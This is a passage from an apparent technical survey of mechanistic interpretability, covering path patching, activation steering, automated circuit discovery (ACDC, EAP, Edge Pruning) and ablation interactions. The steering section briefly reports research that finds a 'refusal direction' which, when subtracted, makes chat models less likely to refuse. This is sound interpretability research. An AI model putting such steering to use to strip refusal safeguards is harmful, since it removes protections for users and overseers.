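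Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. They removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then checked whether the two still agreed. When they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the 26-head circuit stayed close to the model and the smaller one did not. But when they searched for the worst sets to remove, the 26-head circuit differed from the model by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The smaller circuit did about as badly in that search. The 26-head circuit is therefore good evidence of how the model usually solves the task, but it doesn't include everything the model can use.

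The circuit also suggests a way to mislead the model. If the model answers by avoiding a repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away raised the rate at which GPT-2 small ranked "John" above "Mary" from 0.7% to 23.4%. In a control where the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this attack without knowing the circuit.

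A stronger test is whether the circuit explains anything beyond its own task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, first reproduced it in GPT-2 medium, again letting the MLP outputs change. They then studied prompts that list three coloured objects and ask for the colour of one. When they selected the top 2% of heads at each stage of patching, the two circuits contained 32 distinct heads, 25 of which belonged to both. Mostly the same heads detected the repeated word and copied the answer. Between these steps, the coloured-objects circuit used three heads that gather information about the question instead of the inhibition heads.

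GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition heads were active on this task but spread their signal over all the colours, including the correct one. When they adjusted four heads from this part of the circuit to act as they do on the names task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the names circuit. This is better evidence than the overlap in heads, because two circuits can share heads that do different things in each.

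### Giving each path its own input

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching from single edges to any set of paths. Take two components, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that add to the stream one after the other. The output is

$$f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x .$$

As with the two MLPs discussed earlier, this network has four paths but only three terms. The input $x$, however, appears four times, once for each path. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues copy every shared part of the graph until each path has a separate copy of the input, and then number the copies:

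$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0 .$$

If all four inputs are equal, this is the original network. The path through both components starts at $x_3$, so one can test whether $f_1$ ignores what $f_0$ adds by setting $x_3$ to a second text and leaving the other three inputs unchanged.

Suppose $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(y) = y^2$, the original input is 1, and the replacement is 0. The original output is 3² + 3 = 12. Replacing $x_3$ gives 1² + 3 = 4, a fall of 8. Replacing $x_2$ gives 2² + 3 = 7, a fall of 5. Replacing both gives 0² + 3 = 3, a fall of 9, although the separate falls sum to 13. Even though each path has its own input, the effects of changing those inputs separately don't have to sum to the effect of changing them together.

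A hypothesis in this framework is a set of paths that supposedly matter. All other paths start from the same second text. Using the same text keeps paths matched, so if $f_0$ cancels part of $x$, the two paths involved still cancel. It also lets the program compute shared parts once, which is essential in a network with billions of paths.

The test compares the resulting output with the original. Let $U$ be the average size of the difference under the hypothesis, and $U_0$ the average difference when none of the paths under study keeps its original input. The proportion explained is

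$$1 - \frac{U}{U_0} .$$

A hypothesis that includes every path scores 100% by definition. A score can fall below zero if keeping only a few paths disturbs the model more than replacing every path.

### Testing the account of induction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this to a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. One first-layer head attended to the previous token, and two second-layer heads behaved like induction heads. In the usual account, the value input to those two heads depends only on the token they attend to, the query input only on the current token, and the key input only on what the previous-token head adds.

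The measure was the absolute change in prediction error on each token of ordinary web text. Zero per cent means doing no better than replacing everything that reaches the two induction heads.

| Paths included | Value | Query | Key | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual account | 64.1% | 48.7% | about 53% | 28.2% |
| With positional routes | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| With a three-token context | – | – | – | 55.2% |
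| With general copying | – | – | – | 73.5% |

The joint score is so much lower because each separate test leaves the other two inputs untouched, while the joint test restricts all three, so their errors occur together. These errors partly overlap, since the separate tests leave about 36%, 51% and 47% unexplained and the joint test leaves 72%, which is less than their sum.

The first refinement dealt with first-layer heads that partly attend to their own position. Such a head adds a transformed copy of the current token, which the induction heads can use as well as the embedding. Adding these routes raised the joint score to 48.6% without changing the basic explanation, because the routes carry information about the same token. For the key, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also dropped everything before the immediately preceding token, and the score hardly rose.

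That pointed to earlier tokens. Another first-layer head attended to several recent tokens, which would let the model match a sequence of two or three tokens instead of one. Allowing a three-token context brought the joint score to 55.2%. This result also fits the corrected diagram from Elhage and colleagues, in which two induction heads in a similar model rely on such a head.

To find what was still missing, the researchers looked at individual tokens on which the restricted model did worse than the original. Many were names that had already appeared in the text. One of the two induction heads seemed to copy such words because they were likely to recur, whether or not the preceding words matched. Including the paths for this copying raised the score to 73.5%.

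Adding paths makes a higher score easier to get, so the rise from 28.2% to 73.5% isn't impressive by itself. It is more useful to know that each addition corresponds to something specific the heads do. The usual account of induction was never meant to cover everything these heads do on ordinary text, such as general copying, which is a different behaviour in the same head. The low starting score therefore doesn't mean that the account is 72% wrong.

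On the GPT-2 number prompts, a much simpler hypothesis, in which only two of the 144 heads respond to the original number, recovered 72.8% of the model's behaviour. Letting eight heads respond recovered 98.0%. All the MLPs could also respond to the original number, so these eight heads don't produce the answer alone.

The other 136 heads may still play a part despite the 98% result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare the problem to a majority vote among identical voters. Any majority reproduces the result perfectly, and the smallest one ranks best under the test, even though every voter took part. The test measures whether a set of paths is sufficient on the chosen texts, not whether it includes every path that contributes.

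### Adding a vector

Replacing a term is the same as adding the vector $z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}}$. In activation steering, researchers add a vector of their own choosing to the stream, usually so that all later components receive it:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v .$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Adding the same vector at every position is equivalent to changing the output bias of the preceding layer, so the steered model is still an ordinary transformer with one extra constant term in its residual stream sum.

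A common way to choose $v$ is to average the stream over texts that show a behaviour and subtract the average over texts that don't. Arditi and colleagues (2024), as described by Barez and colleagues, did this for refusal. They compared prompts that a chat model refuses with matched prompts that it answers, and searched over layers and token positions for the difference that worked best. Adding the vector made the model more likely to refuse, and intervening against it made refusal less likely. According to Barez and colleagues, such interventions can change refusal strongly, but the best way to construct the direction varies between models.

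One can also derive a direction from the weights. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) start from a vector $n$ that picks out a logit difference. With attention weights fixed and normalisation set aside, a head's direct contribution to that difference is proportional to

$$n^{\top} W_U W_{OV}\, x = \big((W_U W_{OV})^{\top} n\big)\cdot x .$$

The vector in brackets is the direction in the head's input that matters for this output. MLPs require a linear approximation, so for them the direction depends on the point where the approximation is made.

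Without normalisation, the direct effect of adding $\alpha v$ to the stream is to change the logits by $\alpha$ times the projection of $v$ onto the output direction. The effect through later components can be very different. For example, if $v = (0, 1)$ is inserted into the toy stream just before the MLP, its projection onto the output direction is 1, so based on the direct effect alone it should favour token A.

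| Strength $\alpha$ | MLP's input | MLP's term | Logit difference without normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) | (0, 3) | 7 |
| 1 | (3, 2) | (0, 0) | 5 |
| 2 | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | 6 |
| 4 | (3, 5) | (0, 0) | 8 |

As $\alpha$ increases, the vector at first works against token A because it silences the neuron. The direct effect outweighs this only once the neuron is off. Someone who tested only $\alpha$ = 4 would see a successful insertion and miss that the same vector had switched off the MLP. With normalisation, a very large $\alpha$ also pushes the rescaled stream towards the direction of $v$, so later components receive almost the same input on every text.

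A successful insertion shows that the model's behaviour responds to a change in that direction, but the model may not normally produce the behaviour that way. Suppose that the first coordinate of a stream varies with some concept but no later component uses it, while the second never varies on ordinary text but strongly affects the output when changed. The stream's projection onto the vector (1, 1) then correlates with the concept, and adding the vector changes the output, even though the model doesn't use the concept. Makelov and colleagues described this kind of unintended route in 2024, and Barez and colleagues give it as a reason not to treat steering as an explanation.

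Searching for the most effective layer and position adds to this problem, because it selects vectors for their effect. Barez and colleagues also note that a direction found on one set of texts may not work on another.

Two methods from 2026 move the stream along curved paths instead of a straight line. Wurgaft and colleagues follow a curved surface in activation space, because some concepts seem to lie along curves. Raval and colleagues apply a nonlinear transformation to the activations, shift the result, and map it back. Staying close to activations that the model produces should reduce the risk of triggering a route it doesn't normally use. This doesn't identify the components that respond, but path patching can help with that. A researcher can test which edges carry the effect by giving $h + \alpha v$ to one reader at a time and leaving $h$ for the rest.

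## Searching for the connections that matter

Path patching measures the effect of one edge, but the graph doesn't show which edges to test. GPT-2 small has the same 32,491 edges for every task. Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, tracing the largest effects back from the output. Several programs now automate this search, but they estimate the importance of edges in different ways and often return different circuits for the same behaviour.

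### ACDC

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), from Conmy and colleagues, follows the manual procedure closely. It takes a set of texts, a corrupted version of each, and a threshold τ. It first runs the model on the corrupted texts and saves every component's term. To remove an edge, it gives the reader the sender's saved term in place of the original one. It measures the damage by the KL divergence between the full model's predictions $p$ and the reduced graph's predictions $q$,

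$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)} ,$$

which is zero when the predictions are identical and positive otherwise. With $G$ for the full graph and $H$ for what remains of it, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Set $H$ equal to $G$.
2. Sort the components from the output back to the input.
3. Take the next component in this order, and go through the edges that enter it, starting with the latest sender.
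4. Remove one of these edges provisionally, which gives $H_{\text{new}}$, and run the model.
5. If $D(G\|H_{\text{new}}) - D(G\|H) < \tau$, make the removal permanent. Otherwise put the edge back.
6. When every component has had its turn, return $H$.

The toy model has six edges. Suppose that the original and corrupted texts end in the same token, so the embedding (1, 0) at this position is the same in both. The head's term changes from (2, 1) to (1, 1) because of earlier tokens. To keep the numbers simple, leave out normalisation and measure damage by how far the logit difference moves from its original value of 7. With a threshold of 1.5, the algorithm makes these decisions:

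| Edge tested | Logit difference without it | Added distance from 7 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP to output | 5 | 2 | Keep |
| Head to output | 6 | 1 | Remove |
| Embedding to output | 6 | 0 | Remove |
| Head to MLP | 4 | 2 | Keep |
| Embedding to MLP | 6 | 0 | Remove |
| Embedding to head | 4 | 2 | Keep |

A single chain remains, from the embedding through the head and the MLP to the output, with a logit difference of 6. The search removes the embedding's direct edges because they carry the same vector on both texts, even though the embedding supplies 2 of the neuron's total input of 3 on the original text.

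The threshold limits the damage from each removal, but the total can exceed it. At a threshold of 2.5, the algorithm would remove the MLP's edge to the output (a distance of 2) and then the head's (1 more), and nothing would be left. Damage also accumulates in real models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on five Pythia models with thresholds between 0.00025 and 0.0016. The circuits they used to choose these thresholds had divergences of 0.24 to 0.50.

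The best-known result is for prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already traced this Greater-Than behaviour by hand, using corrupted texts with starting years that end in 01, which rule out almost no continuation. ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the manual circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. This is strong evidence that the edges ACDC kept were relevant, but weaker evidence that it kept every relevant edge, since a type counts as found if only one of its members is.

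Conmy and colleagues also report failures. They tested ACDC on two tiny transformers that the compiler Tracr had built from known code, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC did badly when it replaced terms with those from corrupted inputs, but recovered the circuits perfectly, at any threshold, when it replaced them with zeros. On the Mary-and-John sentences, it missed the negative name movers when it measured the logit difference. Removing a head that works against the answer improves the logit difference, so ACDC discards it. KL divergence penalises a change in either direction, but even then ACDC recovered these heads only at very small thresholds.

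The order of the tests matters too. If two senders do the same job, the algorithm can remove the first one it tests, and it must then keep the second. Conmy and colleagues saw the order change the result in one case, an induction task. Chen and colleagues later shuffled the heads within each layer, whose order has no meaning in the model, and reran ACDC on the Mary-and-John sentences with a fixed threshold. The circuits averaged 353 edges and 90.75% accuracy. Only 174 edges appeared in every run, while 608 appeared in at least one.

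### One gradient for every edge into a reader

ACDC has to run the model again for each edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) can estimate the effects of all edges together because a reader's input is a sum.

Let $m$ be the measure of the behaviour, such as a logit difference, and let $x_v$ be the stream that reader $v$ takes in. Patching the edge from sender $u$ changes that input by $t'_u - t_u$, the sender's corrupted term minus its original one. To first order, the measure changes by

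$$(t'_u - t_u)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v} .$$

Every sender's term enters $x_v$ with a weight of 1, so the same gradient applies to a change in any of them. GPT-2 small has 445 readers (432 query, key and value inputs, 12 MLPs and the output), so 445 gradients are enough for all 32,491 edges. If each gradient is taken at the stream, before the reader's normalisation step, it includes the effect of rescaling to first order.

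The calculation needs three passes through the model. A forward pass on the original text gives every $t_u$, and another on the corrupted text gives every $t'_u$. One backward pass from the measure gives all the gradients, because backpropagation computes each reader's gradient as it moves from the output to the input. The scores can then be calculated with dot products alone. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, a 2024 paper that applies the method to a different kind of language model, sums each edge's score over token positions and averages it over examples. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which introduced EAP, then keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores.

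In the toy case, the gradient at the output is (1, 1). The neuron is on, so the gradient at the MLP's input equals the neuron's input weights, (2, −3). The head's term changes by (−1, 0), which gives exactly correct scores of −1 for its edge to the output and −2 for its edge to the MLP.

The estimates are right because the neuron stays on. If the head's corrupted term were (−1, 1) instead, the MLP's input would be (0, 1), its neuron would receive −3 and switch off, and the MLP's output would fall by 3. The estimated change would be (−3, 0)·(2, −3) = −6, twice the true effect. If the two texts were swapped, the neuron would be off before patching, so its gradient would be zero and the edge would score 0, although patching it would raise the output by 3. Attention has similar flat regions. The derivative of an attention weight $p$ with respect to its own pre-softmax score is $p(1-p)$, which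 is only about 0.01 when the weight is 0.99.

Using KL divergence as the measure causes a more basic failure. When nothing has been patched, KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and every edge gets a score of zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* therefore uses task-specific measures.

Integrated gradients fix much of this by averaging the gradient over several points between the original and corrupted values. In the toy case that failed, the MLP's input moves from (3, 1) to (0, 1), and the neuron is on for the first half of that path. The average gradient is (1, −1.5), so the estimated effect is (−3, 0)·(1, −1.5) = −3, which matches the true effect. KL divergence also has a usable gradient away from the starting point. Hanna and colleagues use integrated gradients in their method EAP-IG, which finds more faithful circuits than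 plain EAP, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025).

The repair is incomplete. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* describes a variant in which every edge moves part of the way at each step, so the average gradient reflects a model in which every edge is changing, not just the one in question. The toy estimate is exact only because a single sender changes and a single reader is nonlinear.

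Both versions also score each edge separately. Makou and colleagues point out that the top $k$ edges may not be connected, and an edge into a component is useless if none of that component's outgoing edges were selected. The selection can also depend on details irrelevant to the task. When Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the Mary-and-John prompts, EAP selected different edges, and the overlap between its selections fell as $k$ rose.

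### Learning a mask on each edge

Edge Pruning considers all the edges together. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, give each edge a mask $z_{uv}$ between 0 and 1, so that reader $v$ takes in

$$x_v = \sum_u \big( z_{uv}\,t_u + (1 - z_{uv})\,t'_u \big) .$$

A mask of 1 keeps the edge and a mask of 0 patches it. In the toy case, with a mask of 0.5 on the edge from the head to the MLP, the MLP's input would be (1, 0) + (1.5, 1) = (2.5, 1).

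The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to bring the circuit's predictions close to the full model's. An extra penalty pushes the number of edges down to a target. The final masks have to be 0 or 1, but gradient descent works on values that can change gradually. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore draw each mask at random from a range slightly wider than 0 to 1 and clip it to between 0 and 1, so masks are often exactly 0 or 1 during training. After training, they round every mask to 0 or 1. They also added a mask for each component's whole output, because the search had trouble reaching small circuits with edge masks alone.

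Because the masks give each reader a different mixture of terms, the program can't pass on only the total. It must store every term separately and add them up again for each reader. At the output of GPT-2 small, this means storing 157 vectors per position instead of the ordinary model's one, plus the corresponding terms from the corrupted text. Bhaskar and colleagues accept the extra memory use so they can optimise edges between distant layers. For CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges, they used 32 H100 GPUs.

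A single H100 was enough for GPT-2 small. The comparison of the three methods used Mary-and-John sentences from 30 templates. Each method removed about 96.6% of the edges, and the resulting circuits were tested on sentences the search had not used.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
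| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

At this size, the ACDC and EAP circuits did worse than choosing between the two names at random, which would give a divergence of 0.69. Edge Pruning has an advantage here because it minimises the divergence in the table, whereas ACDC checks it one edge at a time. Edge Pruning's running time barely grows because the number of training steps is fixed. The methods' results were much closer on simpler tasks, such as a version with a single template. Edge Pruning also recovered the known circuits of two Tracr models perfectly.

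An optimiser that can adjust thousands of masks at once may also find circuits that the model does not have. Conmy and colleagues tested this on an earlier method that learns masks for whole components, running it on both trained and "reset" networks. It improved its score on the reset networks too, particularly when it replaced activations with zeros. Bhaskar and colleagues' test on separate examples guards against fitting particular sentences, but not against finding circuits that the model lacks.

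### Removing heads before the search

A cheaper approach is to shrink the graph first. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, short for accelerated path patching, borrow a method that engineers use to make models smaller. It scores each attention head from its weights and activations and discards the lowest. On its own this tends to throw out heads that respond only to particular inputs, such as induction heads, so they add a second score based on the difference between original and corrupted activations:

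$$\tilde S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{corr}}\rVert_2 .$$

A head that behaves the same on both texts scores near zero with this method, even if the task depends on it. The paper therefore runs automated path patching on the heads that either method selects.

On two GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models, this first stage removed 56% of the heads on average, and the whole procedure was 60% to 93% faster than path patching alone. The circuits were somewhat worse, restoring 70% of the original logit difference on average, compared with 76% for path patching alone. Heads discarded in the first stage cannot be recovered later. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the fast method found 18 of the 21 heads that path patching found, but in GPT-2 large it found only 92 of 193. It also ignores MLPs, so it does not help with behaviours that depend mainly on them.

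### What counts as a faithful circuit

Rankings of these methods depend on the test. Makou and colleagues report that a version of EAP-IG has the best average score on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025). Chen and colleagues say this benchmark rewards circuits that perform well with as few components as possible. In Makou and colleagues' own experiments on copying a sequence of tokens, EAP-IG was far behind ACDC at the same circuit size. The last column shows EAP-IG's accuracy with a larger circuit.

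| Model | ACDC | EAP-IG, same size | EAP-IG, larger circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 42% | 24% | 36% (1.5 times the edges) |
| Pythia-160M | 92% | 15% | 49% (2 times) |
| Pythia-410M | 96% | 9% | 58% (3 times) |
| Pythia-1B | 93% | 6% | 58% (3 times) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 88% | 2% | 60% (5 times) |

ACDC's lead took a lot of compute, with the pipeline for 75 circuits using about 736 GPU-hours. ACDC also did very badly on Bhaskar and colleagues' thirty templates, so a benchmark average is a poor basis for choosing a method for a new task. Measuring the faithfulness of the particular circuit is safer.

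Researchers measure faithfulness in several ways. KL divergence compares the circuit's predictions with the model's for every token in the vocabulary. The logit difference is the gap between the scores of two tokens, and accuracy measures only which of the two scores higher, so a circuit can have perfect accuracy and still predict quite differently from the model. Researchers also remove the circuit from the full model and check that the behaviour disappears.

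A circuit's measured effect also depends on which edges the test keeps. An edge-level test keeps only the edges in the circuit, while a source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. In the toy case, ACDC removed the head's edge to the output but kept its edge to the MLP. The edge-level logit difference is 6. A source-level test would restore the head's edge to the output and give 7, a perfect score, even though the circuit leaves out a seventh of the effect.

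Makou and colleagues measured this gap on the edges their copying circuits shared. Accuracy was between 12% and 62% at edge level and between 51% and 99% at source level. The gap grew from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest. Most published circuits have only source-level scores. Wang and colleagues' 87% is also a source-level score, because they kept or replaced whole heads and left all the MLPs in place. It supports their choice of heads but gives little evidence about the connections between them.

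### Two circuits with almost no edges in common

Chen and colleagues asked whether a search could find a second circuit for the same task if it had to avoid the first. They used DiscoGP, a mask-learning method similar to Edge Pruning, and set everything outside the circuit to zero. They call a circuit that still works under this condition a sheaf. After finding one set of edges $R$, they searched again with an extra penalty,

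$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e) ,$$

where $|E|$ is the number of edges in the graph and $\sigma(l_e)$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the new search favours edge $e$.

For the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both chose the right name every time, but they shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, though two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, or 1.9%. On eight other benchmark sets, mostly about grammar, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%.

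This is a serious problem for treating a sufficient circuit as the mechanism, because both circuits meet the usual criteria and at most one could be the unique answer. Chen and colleagues also conclude that both are active when the model runs normally, but their own reverse test makes that doubtful. Removing the first circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to 46%, about chance, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. The second circuit therefore did not perform the task in the full model without the first, perhaps because it needed the 96 missing edges or because the rest of the model interfered with it.

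They then repeated the search 20 times. Only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, and 20 when they left out the overlap penalty. Chen and colleagues read this as a failure to converge on a common core. But 20 random sets of about 1,000 edges would almost certainly have no edge in common, so even 11 is a lot, especially when the search was penalising overlap. Those few edges were also effective. A circuit of 11 shared edges had an accuracy of over 90%, and an exhaustive search within it found three edges that reached 86.7%:

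1. from the embedding to the MLP in layer 0,
2. from that MLP to the value input of head 10.7,
3. from head 10.7 to the output.

Head 10.7 is one of the two negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. In this circuit its query and key receive nothing that varies between positions, so it should attend equally to all positions. It would then lower the logits of both names, but "John" more than "Mary" because "John" occurs twice. If this explanation is right, the circuit gets the answer by counting names, using a head that normally lowers the logit of the correct name. The circuit would then be sufficient and highly compact but misleading about how GPT-2 small does the task.

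Chen and colleagues also tested whether the three edges were necessary. With all three banned, the search could not find a circuit above 80% accuracy. It succeeded only when they split the sentences by the order in which the two names are introduced and searched each group separately. They take this as evidence that no edge is essential. However, the separate searches may have solved an easier task, because the right answer is always the first name in one group and always the second in the other, so a circuit no longer needs to detect which name is repeated.

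Their theoretical explanation is that there are far more subsets of edges than distinguishable results. GPT-2 small has more than $10^{1900}$ subsets of 1,000 edges, while the task only requires one logit to exceed another. If contributions add up approximately linearly, many different subsets must give nearly the same total. This proves that alternative subsets exist, but it doesn't prove that the model relies on them.

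It also suggests that a stricter measure should leave fewer alternatives, and an experiment with Edge Pruning supports this. When Chen and colleagues trained the masks only to pick the right name, the two least similar runs overlapped by 6.4%. When they trained the masks to match the full model's predictions over the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 34%.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

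Makou and colleagues tested whether ordinary changes in the input are enough to lead ACDC to different circuits, and whether the differences matter. In their copying task, the model reads five tokens, a target token, ten other tokens and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. They grouped tokens into four bands by how common they were in the training data, then drew from one band or from a mixture of all four. With five Pythia models, these five conditions and three samples for each combination, they obtained 75 circuits.

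In the table, overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The "common core" is the edges that appear in all five conditions, and its score is its accuracy as a fraction of the full circuit's.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy of common core | Benefit to other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 71% | 81% |
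| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 53% | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 45% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 14% | 97% |

The last column covers edges that ACDC selected in only one band. When Makou and colleagues added them to the common core, accuracy on the other bands rose by 81% to 97% of the gain on the band where ACDC had found them. On their own, the edges gave an accuracy of zero, and only about 1% of them appeared in all three samples from their band. These results suggest that the edges are not parts of a specialised mechanism, such as one for rare words.

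Most of the variation comes from the search. Two samples from the same band gave circuits almost as different as two from different bands, yet a circuit from one sample worked just as well on another. ACDC keeps some edges and removes others that could replace them, and small differences in the text can change which ones it keeps.

Unlike Chen and colleagues, Makou and colleagues found that a substantial part of the circuit was stable. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions made up at least 99% of the difference between the common core and the full circuit. The core also contained a disproportionate number of previous-token heads and induction heads, including every induction head they identified in Pythia-1B. So the familiar account of copying applies across these circuits, even though their exact edges differ. They recommend running a search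 at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

To check whether their method could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one that required copying from the prompt and one that required a memorised table. The first token of the prompt set the rule. In six models, knocking out attention heads damaged performance on the copying rule, and knocking out MLPs damaged performance on the table rule. ACDC circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This makes the negative result on the frequency bands much more convincing. However, ACDC kept or removed each edge at all token positions together, so the result doesn't rule out that the bands use the same edge at different positions.

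These results affect how to interpret comparisons between circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues used Edge Pruning to ask whether CodeLlama-13B evaluates expressions such as "(not False) and False" the same way when given instructions as when given three worked examples. They found one circuit for each kind of prompt.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instructions | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
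| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Found with instructions | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

The two circuits share 35% of the edges found in either one. That is far more than chance would produce, but the other 65% may not reflect a difference between the prompts, because repeated runs on a single task have given overlaps about as low, both with ACDC on Pythia-1.4B and with Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small. The circuits' accuracies are better evidence. On prompts with instructions, the circuit found with examples did nearly as well as the one found with instructions. On prompts with examples, the circuit found with instructions was almost 13 percentage points less accurate than the one found with examples, so the model probably uses some connections for the worked examples that it doesn't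 need for instructions alone.

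## Why the effects of removal do not add up

ACDC tests one edge at a time, and most ablation studies remove one component at a time. The separate effects often don't add up, so these tests don't reliably predict what happens when several components are missing. The terms in the residual stream add exactly, but the components that read them are nonlinear, so the effect of losing one term depends on which others are present.

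Let $\Delta_A$ be the fall in some measure of the output, such as a logit difference, when an experimenter removes component A. Let $\Delta_B$ be the fall for B alone and $\Delta_{AB}$ the fall when both are gone. The interaction between A and B is

$$I_{AB} = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B .$$

The interaction between two components is the damage from removing both minus the sum of the damage from removing each alone. It is zero when the effects add up, positive when joint removal does more damage than the separate removals predict, and negative when it does less. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) computes this difference for pairs of a head and an MLP in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and reports that it is not negligible.

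### Two readers that mislead in opposite ways

Let A and B add the terms $a = b = 1$, which are single numbers here instead of vectors. The table shows the output of two possible readers.

| Terms present | Threshold reader, max(0, a + b − 1) | Capped reader, min(a + b, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only one | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The threshold reader is a ReLU neuron with a bias of −1. Removing either term lowers its output by 1, and so does removing both, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Single-component ablation would attribute the full output of 1 to both A and B, for a total of 2. From those results alone, one would also expect B to contribute 1 after A is removed, but it contributes nothing.

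With the capped reader, removing either term alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output by 1, so the interaction is +1. A researcher who ablated only one component at a time would conclude that neither A nor B matters, and deleting both on that basis would eliminate the output.

A gate that needs several features (directions that stand for recognisable properties) at once is a threshold reader, so removing those features together has less effect than the sum of the separate removals. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports this pattern in 94.1% of 5,000 measurements on a biology model, from which researchers removed features three at a time. Joint removal had more effect than the sum in only 0.14%. The paper concludes that the model has no gates that need several features at once, but the result is better evidence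 against capped backups.

Interactions can also arise when every step is linear, if B reads A's term. Suppose A adds 1 and B adds −0.7 times whatever A adds, so the output is 0.3. Removing A lowers the output by 0.3, because B's term disappears too. Removing B raises it by 0.7, and removing both lowers it by 0.3. The interaction is the drop from removing both minus the two separate drops, or 0.3 − 0.3 − (−0.7) = 0.7.

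For a single patched component M, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the size of its interaction with everything that bypasses it. If the downstream computation is smooth, the interaction is

$$\delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B ,$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in M's term between the two texts, $\delta_B$ is the change in the rest of the stream, and $\bar H$ is an average of the output's second derivatives, which measure curvature. The interaction vanishes if the downstream computation is linear plus a constant, and it stays small if the two texts are nearly alike.

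Some tests of circuit search use models compiled with Tracr, whose correct circuits are known in advance. Tracr keeps each variable in its own part of the stream, so the effects of removal mostly add up. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no measurable interaction for any component or input pair in 99 of 129 such programs. ACDC and Edge Pruning have both recovered Tracr circuits perfectly, but this is therefore weak evidence that a search can handle interactions in a trained model.

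### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Self-repair occurs when later components change in a way that offsets a removal. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers from the Mary-and-John circuit, they found that other heads began to copy the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect on its own set of prompts. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, as one would expect with a capped reader.

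Part of the repair comes from the two negative name movers, heads that lower the logit of a name the model is already about to predict. Removing the name movers leaves these two heads with less to suppress. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on this task to them.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a larger model and on a different task, using a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each attention layer and MLP, they measured its direct effect on the model's preferred token, with the final scale frozen. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts, 15 for each case, and measured the total effect.

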